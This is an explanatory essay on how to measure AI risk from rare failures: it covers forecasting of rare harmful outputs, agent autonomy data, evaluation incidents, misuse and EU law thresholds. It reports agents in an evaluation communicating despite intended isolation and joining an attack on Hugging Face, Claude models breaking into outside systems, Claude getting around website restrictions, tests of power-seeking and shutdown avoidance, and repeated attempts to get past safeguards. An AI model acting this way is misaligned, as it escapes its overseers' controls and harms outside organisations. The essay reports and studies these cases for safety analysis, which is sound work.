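A developer might test a model on a thousand queries before it answers billions. If it never fails in the test, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3 million failures per billion queries.

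*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describes a way to get more information out of each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure p by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

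Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger deployment will include riskier queries than any in the test. To forecast how risky, the researchers convert each p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Statistical theory suggests that for the highest scores, the relationship is roughly a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

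The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability. Every tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies log p by the same fraction.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by five-sixths.

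| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 780 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 47 |

Small risks also add up across queries. The probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%.

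Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used another model to help write 100,000 requests for each substance, then made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked the forecasts against groups of up to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

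The forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. The method was better at predicting how common high-risk queries would be, and was typically off by a factor of six or seven.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

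The method makes it possible to estimate, before deployment, the risk of failures that have not yet happened, much as the FAA uses engine shutdowns to judge the risk of losing both engines. But the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a factor of a million. They also assumed that deployment queries resemble test queries. People who want to misuse a model will change their requests until one works, so the forecasts could be much too low for these users.

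### How much autonomy people give agents

The number of people who use an agent doesn't show how closely they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code and a sample of about 1 million tool calls made by other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

Claude Code usually works in short bursts, with a median of about 45 seconds before it stops. But the longest 0.1% of bursts grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

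Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. New users tend to check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they want to change something. They also interrupt because the agent is slow or because they have already received enough help. Their higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent made more mistakes for them, and interruptions are as hard to interpret as robotaxi disengagements.

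Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls from other companies' agents had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Claude produced these estimates and sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

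The unit matters here too, because a low rate per call can mean a high rate per task. If an agent makes 100 tool calls during a task and 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action is about 55%, though it could be far lower if such actions cluster in a few tasks. Anthropic can't tell whether they do, because it can't reliably link the separate calls of its customers' agents into complete tasks. Its sample also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it.

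### Failures in evaluations and internal use

Public user numbers leave out the agents that AI companies run themselves, which have caused some of the most serious known failures. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 communicated anyway. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the agents coordinated, the attack is much closer to one independent failure than to 700.

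In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have been online. It later found a fourth, from January, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, and the failure rate depends almost entirely on the total by which that number is divided.

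| Denominator | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 7 runs, or 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in the July search | 6 runs, or 1 in 24,000 |
| Later attempts at a simulated task modelled on the incidents, by the model in the most serious one | About 80% |

The lowest rate is reassuring only if the situation stays as rare as it was in those 481 million transcripts. A system can have a very good average and still fail most of the time in one unusual situation, as with robotaxis and freeway roadworks. The problem was smaller in two newer models, but they still took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts at the simulated task.

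Ordinary use would probably not have revealed this behaviour. Each of the seven runs took about 10 to 34 hours of work, while 99.9% of the bursts of work in Anthropic's study of Claude Code lasted less than an hour. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The evaluations also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, and Anthropic found that one of these would have blocked all three July incidents. That is a good reason not to apply the failure rates to public use. But Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious either, and it found the January incident only after seven months.

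Less severe cases have occurred outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around restrictions on real websites and submitting a form it should not have, with minimal impact. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at major AI companies and wants companies to record them systematically. To calculate incident rates from such records, outsiders would also need to know how many hours agents work inside these companies, and with what access and supervision.

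### Other differences from driving

Robotaxi researchers can compare a fleet with human drivers on the same streets. For most things people do with a chat assistant, nobody records how often humans do the same job badly, and it isn't clear which humans to compare the assistant with. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 medical conversations, doctors in 1 of every 100,000, and friends in 1 of every 1,000 (all invented figures). The chatbot is then safer than a friend but more dangerous than a doctor, so its effect on health depends on whom people would otherwise have asked.

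A car crash happens at a known time and place, and the police often record it, but harm from a chatbot may appear weeks after the conversation and have several causes. When a service is growing, this delay makes the harm rate look too low. ChatGPT grew from about 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in the three months to early November 2026. If a harm takes three months to appear, dividing November's cases by November's users would understate the rate by about 17%.

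Deliberate misuse further weakens the link between volume and harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. One capable criminal group could change the risk of such operations far more than a hundred million additional people asking for recipes. Repeated attempts also matter. If each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a model's safeguards, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's cases include only the operations it detected, so a rise in cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

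Robotaxi companies change their software often, and AI companies may change even more in a single update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the April 2025 update replaced the previous version in two days. A weekly user total combines everyone who used any version. Good experiences in March 2025 therefore provided little evidence about the version OpenAI released in April.

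### User numbers in EU law

The EU's AI Act treats wide use as one sign of how much harm a general-purpose model could do. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its size and capabilities, but they also include its number of registered end-users and its reach among businesses. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

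The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach, applying its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health, and take steps to reduce them. OpenAI's user totals are weekly and worldwide, so they can't be compared directly with this threshold.

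Both laws are compatible with a popular service being very safe for each user. Suppose a service with 45 million users seriously harms one user in a million each month, and another with 100,000 users harms one in 10,000. The small service is 100 times as dangerous per user, but it harms 10 people a month while the large one harms 45. A regulator with limited staff has reason to examine the large service first.

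User thresholds work less well for harms that need only one malicious user, or for agents that a company runs internally. The capability criteria in Annex XIII and the computing threshold partly cover these cases because they don't depend on how many people use a model. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Where these rules cover an AI service, researchers could ask for information missing from public user totals, such as how often a safeguard fails in real conversations.
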